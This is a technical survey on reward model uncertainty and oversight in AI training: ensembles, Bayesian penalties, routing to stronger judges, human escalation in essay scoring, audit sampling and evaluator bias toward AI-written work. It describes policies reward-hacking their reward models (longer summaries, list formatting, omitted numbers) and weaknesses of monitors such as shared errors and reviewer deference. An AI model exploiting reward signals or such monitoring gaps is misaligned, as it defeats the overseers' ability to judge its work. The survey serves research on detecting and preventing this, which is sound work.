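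Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by using a last-layer uncertainty estimate. It is similar to the Bayesian formula, but they build the matrix from the embeddings of single responses instead of differences between pairs. Their proof that the estimate bounds the reward model's error assumes an infinitely wide network, so they also tested the estimate in experiments. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from its labels. The uncertainty rose as the gap between the two rewards widened during training. An ensemble of three smaller models tracked the gap less closely, especially on the TL;DR summaries.

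They also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose two reward functions are plausible. One scores response A at 3 and response B at 1, and the other reverses the scores. Taking the worst case for each response gives both a reward of 1. But only one function can be right, and a policy that gives A and B equally often earns 2 on average under either. Their method, AdvPO, therefore looks for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also measures rewards relative to a reference response, such as a human-written one, which cancels any amount shared by the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

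The next table compares policies trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the responses. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without an uncertainty penalty. Anthropic HH is a collection of conversations with an assistant.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH: win / tie / loss | TL;DR: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response against PPO | 34% / 40% / 27% | 50% / 20% / 30% |
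| AdvPO against PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 36% / 40% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 37% / 33% / 31% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

Using uncertainty helped, but the reference responses seem to explain much of the large gain on TL;DR. AdvPO led PPO there by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also had the references.

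Related methods change what the uncertainty applies to. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extends the Bayesian treatment from the last layer to adapters, which gives each reward a normal distribution centred on the usual score, and then subtracts a penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers only whether training should make a response more or less likely. Many algorithms decide this by the sign of the advantage A, the response's score minus the average for its group. If h is the response's embedding and h̄ the group's average embedding, the smallest change in the final layer's weights that could flip the sign is

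Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

A response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 has Δ = 0.25. If the weights could plausibly be off by more than that, the preference data don't determine whether to encourage the response. This measure suits the problem because the amount common to all scores cancels out.

### Errors that every member shares

A penalty based on disagreement does nothing when the members agree on a mistake. If all five members in the earlier example had scored the response at 2, every version of the formula would have returned 2, whatever the response's real quality.

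Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 resulting models at each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on the outputs that a search selected. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

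Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more with each other, including on responses that models from other runs rated lower. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses some errors. In best-of-N sampling on TL;DR, policies using a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. When the researchers used PaLM 2 as the judge instead, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, so an evaluator trained on the same data can hide it.

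Even the pretraining ensembles failed to prevent five kinds of exploitation:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose to about half, although it was only 8% among both preferred and rejected responses in the data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out more numbers, which reduces the risk of a factual error but also makes them less useful.

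Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can agree far from the training data. Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each unit of extra length, though extra length has no real value. For 1 extra unit, the mean of their scores is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. For 10 extra units, they are 10 and 1. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives 0.9 for the shorter response and 9 for the longer one, so the policy still gains by writing more. Taking the lowest score gives the same result. Subtracting the variance does stop the growth, but only at 50 extra units.

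The Bayesian last layer can fail in the same way. If the training pairs often differed in length, H is large in the length direction, and the uncertainty grows no faster than the mistaken reward. Real embeddings have a limited range, so the effect is bounded but still present.

In later theoretical work, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the average of n independently drawn reward models approaches the policy trained on their expected reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not remove errors the models share. If each model's score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of 2, averaging 100 models cuts the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the shared error at 2. The spread between the models' scores is about 1 whether the shared error is 2 or 20, so it doesn't measure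 the shared error.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that measure distance from the preference data directly. Yu and colleagues built one for best-of-N sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treat its prediction error as a sign of an atypical response. The adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's features and P is the prediction. They trained the predictor on GSM8K problems only and then also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

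| Basis for choosing a response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so using the reward model's scores made the selection worse. In those cases, it would have been better to stop using the reward model when uncertainty was high, but a fixed penalty cannot do that.

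This experiment selects among responses from a fixed language model, so the model never adapts to the penalty. The method also scores one response at a time, and some exploitation is visible only across many. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, 8% of responses were lists, so a single list would look ordinary even if it came from a policy that wrote lists half the time. Tracking simple statistics of the policy's output, such as length and format, can reveal changes that a distance score misses.

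### Choosing a reward model for each comparison

If different reward models are good at different kinds of work, a system could pick one for each input, as in dynamic selection. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) does this with BayesianRouter, which chooses among four small reward models. The chosen model picks the better of two responses, and the policy learns from that choice through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs instead of on scores.

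Before training starts, an offline router learns each reward model's strengths from about 50,000 human-labelled pairs of responses. A small language model turns the prompt and both responses into an embedding h. Each reward model n has its own vector Eₙ, and its score for the pair is the product hᵀEₙ. When one reward model is right about a pair and another is wrong, the router adjusts the vectors so that the right one scores higher. A second output predicts separately whether each reward model is right, which lets the router learn from the remaining pairs too.

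During training, the policy's responses change, so an online router keeps updating these vectors. It represents its uncertainty about each vector with a normal distribution whose mean starts at Eₙ, and uses Thompson sampling to choose a reward model for each pair. It draws a random vector for every model, picks the model with the highest resulting score, and updates only that model's distribution. The router therefore tries uncertain models often enough to learn about them. Suppose model A has an estimated value of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and model B has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. B then wins the draw about 31% of the time. If further use leaves B's estimate at 0.5 but reduces its standard deviation to 0.05, B wins only 8% of the time.

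The table's first two columns give win rates against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, and the last two give accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model in each column | 61.9% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 57.0% |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 56.7% |
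| Majority vote, weighted by agreement | 61.7% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 56.4% |
| LASER, an earlier router | 60.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% | 56.4% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 57.4% |

BayesianRouter scored highest in every column, beating the best single model by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and it calls only one reward model per pair. Its practical advantage is somewhat larger, because a user would not normally know in advance which single model was best.

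The offline router's advantage over the best single reward model was much larger on familiar data than on new data. On test pairs from one of its training sources, the router picked a model that gave the right answer 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, the router's accuracy was 87.9% and the best single model's was 87.7%, a difference of eight pairs out of 2,939. Online updating raised the router's accuracy to 88.2% in a simulation on the same pairs.

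These tests leave out every pair on which all four reward models were wrong, so they don't measure shared errors. BayesianRouter also never abstains. Its second output estimates how likely each reward model is to be right, which is close to the definition of competence, but Wu and Lu use it only to improve the offline training.

No true labels are available during training, so for the online signal Wu and Lu give a reward model credit when its label leads to a low DPO loss. The loss is low when the policy has already shifted towards the response labelled as better. A reward model can therefore get credit for matching the policy's current direction, even when that direction is a mistake.

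### Calling a judge when the reward model is uncertain

Another response to uncertainty is to seek a better verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that an automated overseer will often be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it checks, so it must recognise when to seek further guidance. The paper notes that a suitable training loss gives calibrated uncertainty when the model trains on the same distribution of inputs that it will later judge. When a reward model is used to train a policy, the policy's responses change and stop matching the reward model's training data, so this calibration is no longer assured.

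In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Their reward model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference between their rewards. They chose this design because they consider the uncertainty of a single response's score ill-defined, since adding the same amount to both scores would not change the comparison.

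The reward model first computes a raw difference g and a vector φ that represents the pair. The uncertainty and the final difference are

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ) and p = g / u,

where Σ plays the same role as H⁻¹ in the Bayesian last layer, so φᵀΣφ is small for pairs that resemble the training data. A raw difference of 2 implies a preference probability of 0.88. With u = 1.4, the difference shrinks to 1.43 and the probability to 0.81.

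The system calls the judge when u exceeds a threshold, not when the preference probability is close to 0.5, because a stronger judge can make up for missing training data but can't resolve a real tie.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on only 6,766 preference pairs. The table shows accuracy when the judge received the most uncertain pairs, with accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen pairs in brackets.

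| Threshold for u | RewardBench: share sent | RewardBench: accuracy | RM-Bench: share sent | RM-Bench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge never called | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% |
| 1.40 | 9% | 89.2% (87.5%) | 11% | 71.6% (70.0%) |
| 1.35 | 24% | 90.6% (88.2%) | 27% | 76.6% (73.5%) |
| 1.30 | 43% | 91.6% (89.1%) | 44% | 81.9% (77.1%) |
| Judge always called | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% |

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty clearly worked better than choosing at random. On RewardBench, sending 43% of the pairs achieved most of the possible improvement. That run took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for judging every pair. Time fell proportionally less than the number of calls because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs.

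On RM-Bench, low uncertainty did not reliably mean that the reward model was right. On the hard comparisons, where style favors the worse response, accuracy was 65.3% at the lowest threshold and 78.9% with the judge alone. The reward model decided many pairs that the judge would have decided correctly. Style had misled the reward model on those pairs, but they looked familiar enough to have a low u.

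Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. Sending 18% of the pairs to the judge raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the researchers chose a similar number at random. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.4% to 26.5%, compared with 26.0% for random choice.

These gains are small, and chance may explain part of them. Sending a random 6% of pairs to the judge lowered the Arena-Hard win rate to 26.5%, below the result without any judge. Better verdicts on a few random pairs shouldn't make a policy worse, unless mixing the judge's fixed-size rewards with the reward model's graded ones is harmful. A difference of one or two points between training runs is therefore weak evidence.

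The same threshold of 1.30 sent 43% of RewardBench pairs to the judge, but only 9% of the policy's own pairs during training. The policy's responses may have been easier to compare, or they may have looked familiar while containing errors that the uncertainty does not measure. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to human annotators, which would add new kinds of responses to the preference data. The annotators would also need a random sample of the pairs that the reward model kept, to find errors it made with confidence.

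## Records from systems that pass doubtful cases to people

Testing organisations have long divided essay scoring between computers and people. Their records show how they handle doubtful cases when students' results depend on the scores and most answers never get a trusted label.

### Flags and second readers in essay scoring

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, scores essays with an engine called e-rater. The engine measures features such as grammar errors, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them with fixed weights to predict a human reader's score. It also has *advisories*, which flag essays that are off topic, too repetitive or otherwise atypical. A flag indicates that the score is unreliable, and in high-stakes tests ETS typically sends the flagged essay to a person.

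In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found that some advisory flags were more consistent than others at detecting essays that e-rater and human readers would score differently. They also found relatively little scoring difficulty on three of the four writing tasks they examined.

Flags can miss a problem that their designers did not expect. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ran e-rater on 106,239 essays from Babel, a program that strings rare words together into grammatical nonsense. None triggered a flag, and the 2014 version of the engine gave most of them a 4 or 5, far higher scores than a human reader would give.

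E-rater's existing features were enough to detect the Babel essays. On its measure of vocabulary, they did not overlap with genuine essays that had similar scores. But e-rater does not check whether a feature's value is unusual, so the strange vocabulary counted as good writing. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on the same features, and it sorted all 41,260 test essays correctly. Among 434,656 real essays it flagged 90, by the paper's task-by-task count (the abstract gives 76, the figure for one task). Human readers had given 89 of these a score of 1 or judged them unscorable. The classifier learned to recognise essays from one crude generator, so its perfect test result does not show whether it would detect essays by language models.

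The GRE has had a stronger safeguard, because a person reads every essay. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes its "check score" rule. If e-rater roughly agrees with the first reader, the reader's score stands. If not, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. If those two scores differ by more than a point, a third person reads the essay. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, put the permitted gap between reader and engine at half a point on a scale of 0 to 6.

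Suppose the first reader gives an essay 3 and e-rater gives it 4.5. A second reader then gives it 4, so the final score is 3.5. The engine's score has no direct effect on the result, and the rule doesn't require an estimate of the engine's confidence. The rule would also catch a Babel essay if the first reader recognised it as nonsense. But it can't catch an error that the reader and the engine share, and it saves only the cost of a second reader.

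The rate of disagreement can also warn of a fault in the engine. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater to simulate training it on weaker test takers. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, and the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring, probably because people read more essays twice. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) report that e-rater and human readers gave notably different average scores to some demographic groups, but that the rule prevented harm to the test takers' results. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) proposed counting the machine's score towards the grade, which would remove some of this protection.

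### An engine that scores most answers alone

Texas uses only the engine's score for most written answers in its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million written answers in reading and language arts, of which people scored 28.2%. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 a year later.

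The engine gives an automatic zero to blank, very short or copied answers. It scores the rest, and the system sends some of them to people for one of three reasons.

| Reason | Share of short answers | Share of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual text or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |

The confidence comes from a second statistical model, a competence estimator that uses the engine's outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score, which is treated as the right answer. The threshold is a percentile, so it controls the workload rather than the error rate. The system sends people roughly the least confident tenth of the answers to each question, regardless of how often the engine is wrong about them. The shares in the table are above 10% because two successive versions of the engine each flagged answers.

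For short answers, the human scores show that the estimator does find harder cases.

| Agreement on short answers | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Two human readers | 84.8% | 78.9% |

The comparison slightly favours the engine, because the final human score includes an expert's decision wherever two readers disagreed. The random sample also includes answers that the engine would have escalated. About 18% of the short answers outside that sample had low confidence. If the share inside it was similar, escalation would have reduced the engine's rate of disagreement with people from about 13% across the sample to about 10% on the answers it kept.

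The same percentile has very different effects on different questions. Human review added little on one ninth-grade question, where the engine matched the human score on 95.1% of the low-confidence answers and two readers agreed on 94.6%. It added a great deal on one tenth-grade question, where the engine matched the human score on 59.6% of such answers and the readers agreed on 76.6%.

The Agency retrained the engine and its confidence model once, using early human scores from the random sample, and then rescored every answer. This brought the calibration set up to date, but the set consisted mainly of answers on which two readers had agreed, so it was probably easier than the full stream of answers. People gave a zero to at least 97% of the answers flagged for unknown words, so the Agency considered no longer sending these for review.

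Appeals are another source of human scores, but they don't measure the error rate. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that scores changed on about 28% of the roughly 21,600 Texas tests submitted for rescoring. School districts tend to submit tests that are likely to gain points, a rescore cannot lower a result, and people had scored some of the answers originally. Appeals can still show where to check further. For example, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted got a higher score, which would justify a random check of that grade.

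### When escalation improves accuracy

If a system passes a share e of its cases to people, its accuracy changes by

e · (h − a),

where h and a are the accuracy of the people and of the machine on those cases. Low machine confidence is therefore not enough, because the people also have to do better.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used an AI rater to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The rater checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, quoting evidence and giving a rating. The most common rating was its verdict, and the share of valid runs that gave that rating was its confidence.

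| Source of the ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Because these sentences were 14.6% of the total, passing them to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 10.8). The AI's error rate on the 1,638 sentences it kept was about 8%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the result is somewhat optimistic, although other thresholds below 0.74 also helped.

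The gain nearly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and human raters on knowledge, reasoning over long texts, fact-checking and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the human majority on 49.9%, and a confidence-based combination of the two on 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was still right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people, so passing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

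People and models can be equally accurate overall and still be hard to combine. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 items on safety-related tasks such as spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them, and the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5%. A selector that chose the right answer whenever either source gave it would have reached 78.0%, because Sonnet was wrong and the people were right on 12.7% of all items. As with the Oracle in dynamic selection, some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses.

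Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, so it ranked the model's errors moderately well, but good routing also requires estimating whether people would do better.

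All three studies used paid online raters, not specialists. An expert might do much better on the escalated cases, but most oversight systems can't afford an expert for every doubtful case.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may accept it without checking. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. When people saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, close to the 61.5% that people achieved unaided. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements raised accuracy to about 86% where the AI was right, but significantly reduced it where the AI was wrong.

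In a later round, showing evidence no longer improved raters' ratings, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them worse. These raters came from the same pool but had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help was 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters who saw evidence worked later and could include people from previous rounds.

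Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without Sonnet's confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, human accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On items Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, so the overall figure does not reveal the loss of useful corrections. On unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy was 89.7% without help and 81.2% with it. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

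Texas avoids this problem by hiding the engine's score from human scorers. Two readers still disagreed on about a fifth of the low-confidence short answers. Only a quarter of the short answers that people score get a second reading for reliability, so many final scores depend on one person's judgement of a difficult case.

### Auditing accepted verdicts

In most systems with escalation, nobody checks the accepted verdicts, so errors among them go unnoticed unless someone complains. Labels from escalated cases can't substitute for checking them, because the escalated cases are harder. In Texas, the engine's agreement with people on low-confidence short answers was about 18 points lower than its estimated agreement on the rest.

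Random audits solve this problem. Suppose 5% of accepted verdicts were wrong at calibration, and the overseer wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. A person checks a random sample of accepted verdicts, and an alarm goes off if the number of errors reaches a limit. The limits below keep the chance of a false alarm under 5%.

| Verdicts audited | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 5% | Chance of an alarm at 10% |
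|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |

With 50 audits, the overseer would probably miss a doubling of the error rate. With 200 new audits each week, the overseer would have a 2% chance of missing it two weeks in a row and would get about two false alarms a year. If the system accepts 10,000 verdicts a week, a week's delay in noticing the doubling means accepting about 500 extra errors.

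The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of verdicts, so 200 audits are about as informative for ten million verdicts as for 10,000. But an overseer who wants the same warning for each type of work needs 200 audits of each type. Texas's random check covers more than 34,000 answers to each short question, which is enough to track individual questions and groups of students.

These figures assume that the auditor is always right. Suppose the verdicts are pass or fail, and the auditor independently makes a mistake on 5% of them. When the machine's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the rate of disagreement rises from 9.5% to 14%, and detecting the change takes roughly twice as many audits. Deference does more damage, because a larger sample won't reveal the change. If an auditor sees the verdicts and goes along with half of the machine's errors, a true error rate of 10% looks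 like the original 5%.

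## Comparisons of verdicts on human-made and AI-made work

Language models now write many of the essays, translations and papers that people used to write, so an evaluator may face the same task with work from a different kind of author. Researchers have tested how this affects an evaluator's verdicts by giving it both kinds of work and comparing its scores with scores given by people.

### Stories

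*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who or what had written them. Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the stories, judged them on the same dimensions, also without information about the author.

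The human raters scored the two groups similarly, with significant differences only on authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher. The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 dimensions. The table shows five of these dimensions.

| Dimension | Raters: human stories | Raters: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
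| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge was also far more generous than the raters to every story. Generosity towards everyone does not favour either group, so it has to come out of the comparison. If J is the judge's average score and R the raters' average, the quantity of interest is

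(J_AI − R_AI) − (J_human − R_human).

For novelty, this difference is 1.72 − 1.17 = 0.55, so the judge overrated the AI stories by about half a point more than the human ones. For overall creativity it is −0.01, so the judge's gap was no larger than the raters' gap, possibly because the human stories averaged 4.90 on a scale that stops at 5. The difference is positive on nine of the 11 dimensions.

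Most of the raters were not experts, and each story got only about two ratings. The human and AI stories also responded to different prompts. The raters included 105 native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so some raters may have read human stories in an AI's wording. The experiment shows that one judge disagreed with ordinary readers, but it doesn't show that the judge was wrong.

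Tutone and colleagues call the pattern self-preference, but the judge was not scoring its own work. They cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng on a narrower effect, in which a language model favours text it generated itself. An overseer can avoid the narrower effect by choosing a judge that did not write the work, but the AI stories scored higher here even with such a judge.

### When a gap counts as an error

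An evaluator is right to score AI-made work above human-made work when the AI-made work is better, as it sometimes is in machine translation. In the annual WMT evaluation campaigns, experts mark the errors in machine translations and in a human reference translation of the same text. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it ranked first in none of the three pairs, so an evaluator that ranked it first would have been wrong in all three.

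A gap is therefore evidence of evaluator error only if it conflicts with answers that someone can check, or with the scores of experts who don't know the origin of the work. Experts who know the origin, or think they do, may mark the work down because of it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that university admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. Those essays may also have been worse, so the study adjusted for measures of quality and for whether an AI had actually written the essay. Staff formed their suspicions by reading the essays, so removing the author's name does not fully blind a rater.

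### Essays

The clearest evidence of error comes from ETS's essay engine, e-rater, whose developers calibrated it on human essays. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters scored the essays without being told that any were AI-written. E-rater's average score was higher than the raters' for all ten models.

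Average scores don't show how often e-rater scored individual essays too high, but the published score distributions give a lower bound. E-rater gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6, while the raters gave 39% of these essays a 4 or less, so at least 39% received e-rater scores that were a point or more higher than the raters' scores. The last column of the table gives the same lower bound for four of the models.

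| Author of the essays | Expert average | E-rater average | Share overrated by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | at least 29% |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | at least 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | at least 77% |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | at least 77% |

Some of this disagreement would occur between any two scorers, since experts also differ by a point on human essays. Zhong and colleagues did not have the same raters score human essays, and relied on earlier research showing that e-rater agrees well with people. But ordinary disagreement would lower about as many scores as it raised, and here the averages all moved up.

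They attribute the error to essays with almost perfect language and shallow content. The AI essays had fewer errors in grammar, usage and mechanics than the human essays. Human essays with fewer errors tend to have better arguments, so an engine can use a low error count as a sign of a good argument, but a language model can write an essay that has few errors and a weak argument.

The error depended heavily on which model wrote the essay. It was 0.30 points for Gemini and 2.22 for the 2023 Llama model, whose essays the experts considered by far the worst. The human raters gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more. "AI-made" is therefore too broad a category for a single estimate of e-rater's competence.

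Under the GRE's check-score rule, gaps of this size would often bring in a second human reader, but an engine that scores most answers alone doesn't have that protection.

An older experiment shows that the direction of the error can depend on how the scoring model works. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of scoring model on human essays only, then used them to score about 15,400 human essays and 3,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scoring models built on pretrained language models such as BERT rated the GPT essays 10% to 15% higher on average than the human essays. Older neural networks and scoring models with hand-designed features rated the human essays considerably higher.

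No expert scored the GPT essays, so the experiment can't show which scorers were right, though they can't all have been. The BERT-type scorers were more accurate on human essays, with squared errors 10% to 40% lower, but that advantage may not carry over to the GPT essays. Bevilacqua and colleagues found that these scorers gave particular weight to some words that occurred only in the GPT essays, possibly because their pretraining had included similar text.

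### Novels and research papers

In literary translation, readers and automated evaluators came to opposite conclusions. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 avid readers the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each in two English versions: a published human translation and one by a system of AI agents. The readers, who were not told which was which, compared the versions passage by passage and preferred the human one in 522 of 772 cases.

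Three automated evaluators gave the AI version the higher average score. Two were COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE, models trained to predict translation quality from the source and the translation. The third was LiTransProQA, a set of questions about a translation that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered. LiTransProQA scored the AI version at 0.996 out of 1 and the human version at 0.920. All three evaluators' scores correlated negatively with the readers' preferences, from −0.08 to −0.32 depending on the method.

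LiTransProQA's result is partly a product of the experiment. The AI system had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review its drafts and revise those that fell short, which had already steered them towards a high score. The system did not use the other two evaluators this way, and they also favoured the AI version.

The readers' preference does not settle which translation is better, because they judged the English text without checking it against the original. The evaluators may have been right about accuracy and wrong about the reading experience. Suspicion of AI text also played some part in the readers' preference. After reading both openings in full, readers believed that the version they preferred was the human one in 28 of 30 cases, but only 17 of the 30 guesses were correct. Because the guesses were so close to chance, a bias against suspected AI text would have hurt both versions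 almost equally and could hardly explain the full lead of the human translations.

Readers chose the AI translation over the human one in 4% of the passages from one novel and in 88% from another. Older metrics, which count the words that a translation shares with a reference, broadly agreed with expert or reader judgements in only one of seven studies of AI literary translation, according to a review cited in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026).

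The evidence on research papers is thinner. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers based on three different models all gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to matched human ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps. In 30 judgements, they preferred the human paper 17 times and the AI paper 10 times, with three ties. This suggests that the AI reviewers erred in the most extreme cases, but it doesn't show how often they err on ordinary papers, because selecting the largest gaps also selects the pairs where an AI reviewer was most likely to have made a mistake.

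AI reviewers are also lenient in general. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. A high score for an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence of favouritism unless the same reviewer scores comparable human-written papers lower.

### Evaluators that learned from AI responses

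AI-made work is unfamiliar to an essay engine trained on students' writing. Many reward models are trained on preference data that consist mainly of pairs of AI responses, so human-made work is less familiar to them. UltraFeedback, one of the training sets in the *RewardUQ* comparison, is an example of such data. Most of the judge experiments in earlier sections also compared one AI response with another.

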